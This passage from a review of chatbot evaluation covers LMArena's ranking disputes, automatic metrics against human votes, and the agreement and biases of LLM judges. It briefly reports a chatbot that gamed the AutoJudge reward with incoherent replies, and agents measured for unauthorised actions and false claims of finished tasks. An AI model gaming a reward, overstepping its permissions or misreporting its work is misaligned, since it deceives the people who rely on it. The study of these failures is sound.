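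Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies get more of the data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all test prompts and Google 19.2%. On some days, models from these companies appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often, to improve users' experience.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gives 40.9% for open models. The lower figure excludes models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but which aren't fully open-source. Singh and colleagues count those separately, at 29.7%, and estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

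Arena data may be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that the test has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained among human voters.

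Arena has since responded to some of the criticism. It had promised to mark scores as provisional if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a broader rule, under which any model that was on the site anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in. This warning helps readers, but the rule doesn't make public the scores of versions that a company decided not to publish, which Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to disclose.

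### Length and formatting

Voters on Arena tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. In 2024, Arena's founders tried to separate this effect from the content of the answers, a method they call style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four differences between the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For two models i and j, it becomes

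log(P(i wins) / P(j wins)) = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style, and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. LMSYS divides the length difference by the total length of both answers, so 20 words against 40 counts as a much bigger difference than 500 against 520. It then normalises all four differences so their effects are comparable.

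Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and format their answers the same way, an answer one normalised unit longer wins about 56% of the time. Small advantages like this can move a model many places when scores are close. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

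The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It doesn't show that the extra votes for longer answers were mistakes. Explaining each step in a calculation, for example, makes an answer longer and may also make it better. LMSYS acknowledges that its observational analysis can't separate these effects and says that randomised trials would be needed. If longer answers are often better, style control takes away some of the credit a model deserves.

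Critics think voters' taste is a more serious problem. Surge AI says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined, and argues that visitors choose answers that look impressive over correct ones. Two people choosing between A and B at random would disagree half of the time, so the 52% figure suggests either that the votes were close to random or that Surge AI judged by different standards or picked unusual examples. If all votes were close to random, they wouldn't produce the large and consistent differences between strong and weak models on Arena.

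Whether style counts as a bias depends on what the ranking is for. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has good reason to care about layout and length. Someone who needs correct medical information doesn't want a wrong answer to win because it is better formatted. Publishing the ranking with and without style control helps both, although neither version measures accuracy. The right adjustment also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena left style control off by default on its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

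### Arena in late 2026

The platform is now much larger than in the 2024 paper. In April 2026, the text leaderboard had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons across the site by June.

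Arena tightened its filters in July 2025, removing about 10% of votes because their prompts were too common and nearly 4% because users had tried to find out which model they were talking to. It also changed how it reduces the weight of frequent comparisons, which widened the intervals.

In May 2026, Arena added votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes had two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for style.

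Arena has also started to use measures other than votes. A leaderboard from July 2026 combines human preference with the factual accuracy of the answers, which addresses the complaint that voters overlook errors. Agent Arena, launched in June, ranks models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index based on 90,000 such sessions with 27 models. It tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

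These measures depend less on voters' taste and more on Arena's definitions. One score originally measured how quickly a model recovered from errors on the command line, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Arena changed the definition in October 2026, and many models moved in the ranking. A language model now labels the commands that count as failures.

Arena also sells its evaluations to businesses, including the AI developers it ranks. Constantin reports that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that also quotes Arena describing itself as a neutral third party.

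This is a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that customers get better ranks. In December 2025, Arena reduced the need to trust it by publishing the code that calculates its leaderboards, in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Outsiders can run the code on the votes Arena releases, but they can't use it to check how often Arena showed each model, which votes it filtered out beforehand or how many private versions a company tested.

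## Comparisons of human votes with word-overlap and trained metrics

A program can score thousands of replies in the time a worker takes to read ten. If its scores matched people's votes, researchers could test every small change to a chatbot without hiring anyone. The two main kinds of automatic metric they have tried are formulas that compare a reply with a reference reply and neural networks trained to recognise good replies.

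### What the metrics measure

BLEU, from 2002, is a metric for machine translation. It checks how many of the reply's words, word pairs and longer sequences also occur in a reference reply. If Pₙ is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, and b is a penalty for replies that are too short, the usual version is

BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4).

If the reference is "I will be late" and the chatbot replies "I will be there", three of the four words and two of the three word pairs match. BLEU-2, which counts only single words and pairs, is therefore √(0.75 × 0.67), or 0.71. BLEU-4 is zero because the four-word sequence doesn't match, unless the program adds a small constant, as most modern versions do.

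A good reply can also score zero on word-overlap metrics. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as reasonable but shares no words with the reference.

Embedding metrics are meant to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The simplest version averages the lists for the words in each reply and measures the angle between the two averages. BERTScore, from 2019, matches individual words, using embeddings that also depend on the rest of the sentence. These metrics can still be badly wrong. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone has just said how sad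 they feel, and a reply about being "so happy for you" gets a high score, probably because "happy" and the reference's "welcome" have similar embeddings.

Perplexity doesn't compare replies at all. If a language model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₘ) / m).

A model that gives each word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Researchers can use perplexity to test how well a chatbot predicts what a person said next, or have a separate language model score the chatbot's own replies. In the second case, a bland and predictable reply gets a good score.

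### Comparing a vote with a score

To compare a metric's scores with votes, researchers subtract B's score from A's, so that a positive difference puts A ahead. Here are five invented items:

| Item | A's score | B's score | Difference | Human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | +0.12 | A |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | B |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | +0.05 | B |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.18 | +0.20 | A |
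| 5 | 0.29 | 0.28 | +0.01 | Tie |

The sign of the score difference matches the human winner on three of the four decisive items, or 75%. Item 5, a human tie, is harder to score because a metric rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. Researchers can drop the item or count it as half a match, which gives 70%. They can also decide beforehand to treat any difference below a threshold, such as 0.02, as a tie, and the metric then matches the human result on four of the five items.

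A point-biserial correlation also uses the size of the differences. It is the ordinary correlation between the difference and a label coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, and it is 0.85 on the four decisive items. A rank correlation can include the tie by placing it between a win for B and a win for A. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.79 on all five items.

The share of matching signs needs a baseline. In the invented study with 200 items, a program that always picked A would match 106 of the 156 decisive labels, or 68%. A metric that matches 70% of them therefore gives almost no information about single items.

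To test CausalScore, Feng and colleagues compared human votes with metric scores in three ways. Sixteen students voted on replies to 300 conversations from three datasets. Each conversation had one reply by a person and three by chatbots. The first method correlates the points each reply received from the votes with its metric score. The second drops all votes for "both are good" and "both are bad" and calculates a point-biserial correlation. The third turns the metric's scores into votes and adds the metric as a fourth annotator when calculating Krippendorff's alpha.

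With the second method, BLEU's correlation with overall preference was about 0.01 on all three datasets. BERTScore's was between −0.04 and 0.10, and perplexity did no better. CausalScore, which uses trained classifiers to estimate how strongly a reply depends on the earlier messages, had correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. Its correlations with relevance, the quality it is meant to measure, were lower, at 0.32 to 0.40.

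The third method, which treats the metric as a fourth annotator, overstates how well poor metrics agree with the three students, because three of the six pairs of annotators are pairs of students. The students' own alpha was 0.67, so adding an annotator who voted at random would still give an alpha of about 0.34. BLEU got 0.42 to 0.44 for overall preference, although its choices were practically unrelated to the students'.

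### A high correlation over a few systems

These are all item-level figures. At the system level, researchers average the metric scores and the human judgements for each system, then correlate the averages. Averaging cancels out much of the noise, so a metric that correlates weakly with judgements of single items can still rank systems well. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on 10 collections of human ratings. In one collection, with 2,200 conversations by 20 chatbots, the FlowScore metric had a correlation of 0.15 with the ratings of single conversations but 0.91 with the chatbots' average ratings.

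With twenty systems, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.78 to 0.96, which is narrow enough to take the result seriously. Most studies compare far fewer systems. With five, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. A metric that ranked five systems at random would have a 4% chance of a rank correlation of 0.9 or more, so on average about one in 23 such metrics would score that high.

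On a collection with five systems, 11 of the 23 metrics reached a rank correlation of at least 0.9. That is more than chance would produce if the metrics were independent, though many of them work in similar ways. On a second collection from the same researchers, with four systems, five of those 11 had correlations of 0.2 or less. Two other collections contain only two systems each, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, had a correlation of −1 on one and 1 on the other.

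As Ji and colleagues point out, a low p-value only rejects the hypothesis that a correlation is zero. The correlation can still be too weak to be useful. In Yeh and colleagues' largest collection, which has 40,000 replies, one metric's correlation of 0.043 with the ratings was statistically significant, but the metric explained about 0.2% of the variation in them.

### The 2016 test of word overlap

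By 2016, researchers were using BLEU to report progress in chatbots, although almost nobody had checked whether its scores agreed with human judgements. Liu and colleagues checked this by asking 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. They used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five replies: a random one, three chosen or written by different chatbots, and one written by a person for the test.

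The researchers left out two volunteers who agreed little with the rest. The median kappa among the others was about 0.55. When the researchers split the volunteers randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at about 0.95.

| Metric | Rank correlation with ratings, Twitter | Rank correlation with ratings, Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
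| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (longest shared word sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations was significant. BLEU-4's correlation on Twitter is also weaker evidence than it appears, because only four replies scored meaningfully above zero. The rest of the correlation came from the small constant that programs add to the calculation, which lets single words and word pairs slightly affect the score. When the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the", which hardly affect the meaning, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

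With 100 replies per dataset, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2, and probably more because each conversation has five replies. There could therefore still be a weak correlation on the Ubuntu data, but the results show that BLEU can't substitute for the volunteers.

These were ratings, so the exact correlations don't carry over to pairwise votes, which compare two replies to the same message. A rating can be high because the conversation was easy to continue. Liu and colleagues also included random replies, which should be easy to spot and don't appear in a typical comparison of two working chatbots. The basic problem still applies to votes, because if two good replies share no words with the reference, the metric provides no sensible basis for choosing between them.

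### More reference replies

An obvious remedy is to collect more references. For *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) paid workers to write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in a set of everyday dialogues. They then scored a chatbot's reply against the reference it matched best.

In one example, a customer asks for the check and the chatbot replies that it will grab it and be right back. Workers gave this reply the top rating. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 against the original reference, which asks how everything was, but 0.33 with the extra references.

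On 500 replies that workers had rated, the extra references raised every metric's correlation with the ratings, but none reached 0.3. BLEU-2's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and METEOR's from 0.19 to 0.29. The gains levelled off between four and eight references, so collecting dozens more would have added little. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) cites work in which machine-generated references also improved the correlations, which would make the method cheaper.

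With a single reference, most metrics scored human replies below those of some chatbots. Using multiple references corrected this. On BLEU-2, for example, human replies scored 0.051 against 0.066 for the best chatbot with a single reference, and 0.164 against 0.106 with several.

### Metrics that learn from ratings

ADEM, from 2017, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the conversation, the reply and a reference. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) report in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement* that its correlation with human ratings was 0.44, but that the correlation dropped considerably for chatbots that weren't in the training data.

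Deriu and Cieliebak's own metric, AutoJudge, needs no reference. They had five chatbots talk to themselves, collected three ratings for each of 5,000 replies, and trained a network on the rated replies. AutoJudge's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.57, and at 0.54 for a chatbot they had left out of training.

The AutoJudge paper then tested whether AutoJudge could improve chatbots. In the first experiment, AutoJudge chose the best of five chatbots' replies at each turn. People rated the resulting conversations 3.47 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the paper reports no significance test, and if the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the 0.16-point difference would have a standard error of 0.14.

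The second attempt used AutoJudge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot tries out replies and learns to produce those that score well. It failed because the replies became incoherent or useless, even though their scores rose from about 22 to 37. Deriu and Cieliebak think AutoJudge scored empty or endlessly repeated replies highly because its training data contained none. Adding artificial bad examples to that data lowered AutoJudge's correlation to 0.50 and didn't fix the problem. A metric that is accurate on the replies chatbots normally produce can therefore fail when a chatbot is trained to maximise it.

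Three later metrics, all from 2020, do not need human ratings for training. USR combines separate scores for fluency, relevance and the use of given facts. FED uses DialoGPT to compare how likely a pleased or a displeased follow-up message is after the reply. GRADE models how the topic moves from one message to the next.

Two of the three researchers behind Yeh and colleagues' comparison had created USR and FED, but the results don't flatter either. These are rank correlations with ratings of single replies:

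| Metric | TopicalChat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| FED | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

USR's creators collected the ratings for the first two datasets, and GRADE's creators collected the ratings for the next two. Each metric has the best score in the table on its creators' own data. On the Twitter dataset, where neither had that advantage, BLEU did better than both. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the chatbots in that dataset were simple and often gave irrelevant replies, which word overlap is enough to detect.

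FED did better on whole conversations, its intended use, with a correlation of 0.32 on its creators' data, but this fell to 0.12 on the collection with 20 chatbots. A correlation from the paper that introduces a metric is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other chatbots, though this doesn't make the newer metrics worthless.

### When people and metrics picked different winners

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest for chatbots that play a character and get to know the other person. The first round ranked 23 entries on a hidden set of human dialogues, using three metrics: perplexity, word overlap (F1), and how often a chatbot picked the real next message out of 20. In the second round, crowd workers chatted with the best entries and rated how much they enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 4.

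The Hugging Face team won on all three metrics. People preferred Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, which scored 3.11 against Hugging Face's 2.68. Lost in Conversation had come sixth on the metrics, and only the top seven entries advanced.

The organisers read some of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, and they agreed with the workers. The Hugging Face chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it began 107 messages with a word like "what" or "how", while people did so 12 times. Metrics that score one message at a time can't detect this, since each question may be fine by itself.

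The organisers also found that a chatbot could beat every entry on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like". This string of common words scored 19.6, and Hugging Face's chatbot scored 19.5.

Across the five entries with both an F1 score and a human rating, the two have a correlation of 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 0.93. That interval is too wide to show whether F1 is generally a good guide to human ratings. Dinan and colleagues also say they have too little data to measure this.

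Ji and colleagues later compared their human ratings of ten chatbots with word-overlap scores on ConvAI2 data. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88 with the ratings, so the chatbots that people liked best tended to have the lowest scores. The ten chatbots were five designs, each with and without a character to play. The six that people liked best all pick from replies written by humans, while the other four compose their own, and the −0.88 may mostly reflect this difference. Chatbots of that period that composed their own replies tended to use safe, common words, which raises F1 and BLEU scores.

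The metrics that don't use reference responses did better in the same test, but not reliably. FED's correlation with overall ratings was 0.59 or 0.53, depending on the size of the language model, and USR's was −0.23. With ten chatbots, even a correlation of 0.59 could have arisen by chance.

### How noisy labels limit a metric

Some of these low correlations are the fault of the human labels. Suppose a metric predicted exactly how the whole annotator pool feels about each item. It would still disagree with a panel of three voters whenever those three happened to be untypical. If R is the correlation to expect between two separate panels that judge the same items, then

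measured correlation = true correlation × √R,

provided that the metric's errors are unrelated to the panel's random errors. A perfect metric has a true correlation of 1, so √R is the highest figure that any metric can expect.

| Human labels | R | Highest correlation to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example, one vote per item | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Invented example, three votes per item | 0.38 | 0.62 |
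| Invented example, 20 votes per item | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AutoJudge, three ratings per reply | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues, 23 ratings per reply | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ji and colleagues, average ratings of ten systems | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The limit for AutoJudge assumes that its labels were as reliable as an average of three ratings. Two judges typically correlated at only 0.40 with each other, and under that assumption a fourth judge would have correlated at about 0.52 with the average of the other three. AutoJudge, at 0.57, therefore matched the average rating about as well as another person would have. Label noise does not explain BLEU's poor results in Liu and colleagues' study, because the labels there were almost free of noise.

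The share of matching winners also has an upper limit. In the earlier case where 60% of people prefer A on every item, a metric that always picks A agrees with the majority of the public on every item but matches only 64.8% of three-voter majority labels.

Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that unreliable human judgements may mislead researchers about which metric is better, though they say nobody had yet demonstrated this. Random noise alone shouldn't favour any metric, because it lowers every metric's correlation with the same labels by the same factor, but it makes real differences between metrics harder to detect.

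A bias that a metric shares with the voters, such as overvaluing long replies, raises its correlation with their votes. Metrics trained on human ratings are especially likely to learn such biases.

### Where these metrics are still useful

The chatbots in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and many of them struggled to stay on topic or write a correct sentence. Mehri and colleagues expected fluency and relevance to matter less as systems improved, and long-term coherence and common sense to matter more. A metric that mainly detects broken or irrelevant replies has little basis for choosing between two current assistants that both write several good paragraphs. The published correlations therefore shouldn't be applied to today's assistants, and for new comparisons, language-model judges are an alternative to most of these metrics.

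Automatic metrics are still reasonable for narrower jobs. Perplexity takes little computation and can be used during training, when there is no finished chatbot for people to talk to, and a model that predicts human messages very badly is unlikely to be a good chatbot. FED's scores correlated at 0.84 with how free of repetition people found Ji and colleagues' ten chatbots, so a metric may be useful for measuring one fault even if it can't predict the overall winner. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better where the content of a reply is fixed and only the wording varies, as when a booking system confirms a time and place, but they hadn't tested this.

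In all these cases, researchers should first check the metric against a few hundred votes on their own systems. They should avoid using it to choose which systems people judge, because they may exclude the one people would have liked best.

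## Comparisons of human votes with language-model judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that chooses between two responses or scores them in place of a person. It doesn't need the reference reply that BLEU requires or the training on human ratings that ADEM requires. Researchers write their question in plain language and send it to the model with each pair of responses. They still have to check its choices against human votes, and the results are easy to misread.

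### How a judge votes on one pair

The usual procedure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The judge model receives a prompt containing the user's question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The instructions are to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' length, order and names. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a machine-readable code for A, B or a tie.

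The researchers then rerun each pair with the answers swapped. A response wins only if the model picks it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses this rule, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Running each pair once in a random order, as studies do with human voters, halves the number of model calls.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls it a position flip when swapping the two responses changes which one the judge prefers. Exactly one of the two verdicts then matches the human winner, so a single run in random order matches it half of the time on such pairs. Suppose a judge flips on 20% of decisive items and matches people on 90% of the others. A single run then matches people on 82% of all decisive items. Running both orders and dropping the flips gives 90%, but only on the remaining four-fifths of the items.

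Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each answer separately from 1 to 10 and then compared the scores. Scoring takes one run per answer, while the number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of systems.

GPT-4 was weak at judging mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers first had GPT-4 solve the problem alone and then added its solution to the prompt. In one example, GPT-4 correctly calculated on its own that some books cost $280. When judging an answer of $295, it added $100, $90 and $90 and also got $295.

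### The 85% figure from MT-Bench

The claim that LLM judges match people comes mainly from the same paper. Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 questions and a follow-up to each, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Most of the voters were graduate students, and the pay was about $35 an hour, so the results don't describe ordinary crowd workers. Zheng and colleagues report raw agreement between GPT-4 and one person, and between two people.

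| Votes counted | GPT-4 and one person | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First question, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| First question, decisive votes only | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% |
| Follow-up, decisive votes only | 85% | 82% |

Removing ties raises the agreement expected from random votes from a third to a half, and it also removes many of the hardest items. On the first question, GPT-4 and the person both picked a winner in only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between them. In the rest, at least one of the two votes was a tie, and the published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of these. GPT-4's ties include items on which its choice changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% leaves those out too.

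This rule makes inconsistent judges look better. On a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on 64% of items with ties included, and an early Claude model on 53%. Excluding ties narrowed the gap to 87% against 84%, but those figures cover only the items where both the judge and the voter named a winner, which were 63% of items for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude.

Agreement also depends on which chatbots are compared. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. Agreement between GPT-4 and people on decisive votes rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The 85% is an average over these pairings and would be lower in a test of two similar chatbots.

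When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed them GPT-4's explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is evidence that the explanations were persuasive, but not that GPT-4 was right, because the researchers didn't test how many people would have changed their vote after reading an equally fluent argument for the other answer.

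### Why a judge can beat human agreement

A language-model judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if it is no better at judging. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on every item. Two random people then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a program that always picks A without reading anything agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

| How opinion divides on every item | Two people agree | A judge that picks the popular response agrees with one person |
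| --- | --- | --- |
| 60:40 | 52% | 60% |
| 75:25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 80:20 | 68% | 80% |
| 90:10 | 82% | 90% |

A judge can agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other, even if it sometimes picks the less popular response. If people split 80:20 on every item, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a judge that picks the unpopular response on 15% of the items agrees with a random person 71% of the time (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2). The judge's rate can be higher because only one person's tastes and mistakes lower it, rather than two people's.

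Zheng and colleagues show in an appendix how a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore also compared GPT-4 with the majority of the human voters. On decisive votes for the first question, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time and individual people matched it 90% of the time. The 90% figure is a little too high for a fair comparison, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

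The agreement between people determines the highest agreement a judge can reach. Let d be the more popular response's lead in vote share on an item, so d is 0.6 for an 80:20 split.

1. Two people agree on that item with probability (1 + d²) / 2.
2. A judge that picks the popular response agrees with one person with probability (1 + d) / 2.
3. Over many items, the average of d can't be greater than the square root of the average of d².

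If two people agree on a share h of decisive votes, the judge can therefore expect to agree with a person on at most

(1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

of them. For MT-Bench's 81%, the limit is about 89%. GPT-4's 85% was above the human figure but below what a judge that always found the popular answer could have reached.

### Agreement in 2026

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested assistants that book hotels and restaurants for simulated customers. Two people on Prolific judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the customer would find more satisfying, or "About the same". Two LLM judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, judged the same pairs.

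| Votes counted | Judge and one person | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With ties | 59.0% (kappa 0.337) | 47.4% (kappa 0.189) |
| Decisive votes only | 76.3% (kappa 0.525) | 65.1% (kappa 0.304) |

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges are reliable. The judges clearly beat random choice, but their 11-point lead over human agreement is about what one would expect from the calculation above. If two people agree on 65.1% of decisive votes, a judge that always picks the popular response can reach 77.5% agreement. That limit is uncertain by several points because probably only about a hundred pairs had decisive votes from both people.

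The judges also chose ties less often than people did. People chose a tie in 22% of their ratings, Gemma 4 in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. A judge that never chooses a tie can match at most 78% of these people's ratings. When the two judges agreed with each other, their agreement with people on decisive votes rose to 83.2%, but people presumably also agree more with each other on such pairs.

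The largest recent test, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. It ran in March and April 2026, so it doesn't include the newest models. It compares the judges with the human votes on MT-Bench and with the known right answers in JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs that includes mathematics and programming. The last column of this table shows position bias, measured as the distance between 50% and the share of MT-Bench comparisons won by the response in the first position.

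| Judge | Matches people on MT-Bench, ties excluded | Matches the right answer on JudgeBench | Position bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 points |

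Language-model judges have become much better at recognising correct answers, but on MT-Bench they agree with human votes about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. The likely reason is that disagreement among the voters limits this agreement to about 89%, which leaves better judges little room to improve. A high score on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge is better than other current ones.

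Norman and colleagues also report kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and attribute the gap between these and the raw percentages to chance agreement. Chance agreement can't explain all of it, because 84.9% agreement on two-way votes gives a kappa of about 0.70 if A and B are equally common, and they report 0.51 for that judge. Much of the gap seems to come from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas apparently include. A kappa of 0.51 would fit about 67% agreement on three equally common answers, close to the 66% from 2023 with ties included.

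### Which people a judge agrees with

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans the researchers hired. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha compared three open-weight judges' answers on 2,500 of the MultiPref comparisons with the labels from the crowd workers and the experts.

| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd workers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
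| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These figures cover only items on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. With all items included, the differences shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and two of the three intervals reached zero. The differences might arise because developers mostly train models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing the training data. Ties could also matter. If the experts' labels were ties more often than the crowd workers' labels, a judge that seldom chose ties would match the experts less often, regardless of which responses it favoured.

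Changing only the output format had a much larger effect. When Jha switched one judge from answering with a structured record to answering with a single digit, it gave the same answer on only 47.2% of 500 items. The change moved 146 verdicts from A to B and only 3 from B to A. An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt and output format.

### Position bias

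Zheng and colleagues tested position bias with pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude on 24%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the first answer. The test was hard because the answers were nearly equal. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of the pairs.

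By 2026, some judges had almost no average position bias on MT-Bench, but Norman and colleagues found wide variation even among one company's models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points from an even split between first and second responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from one. A judge with no average bias can still reverse its choice when the responses are swapped, if it favours the first response on some items and the second on others. Among the 16 judges tested for this, the median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Jha's smaller judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items.

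A judge can give the same verdict whenever researchers repeat a prompt and still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability (0.992) and also the largest position bias.

The direction and size of position bias depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. Researchers therefore need to measure position bias on their own items. They can do this by running both orders, which requires no extra runs if they already use the two-run rule.

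### Length and self-preference

To test whether judges favour long answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2.

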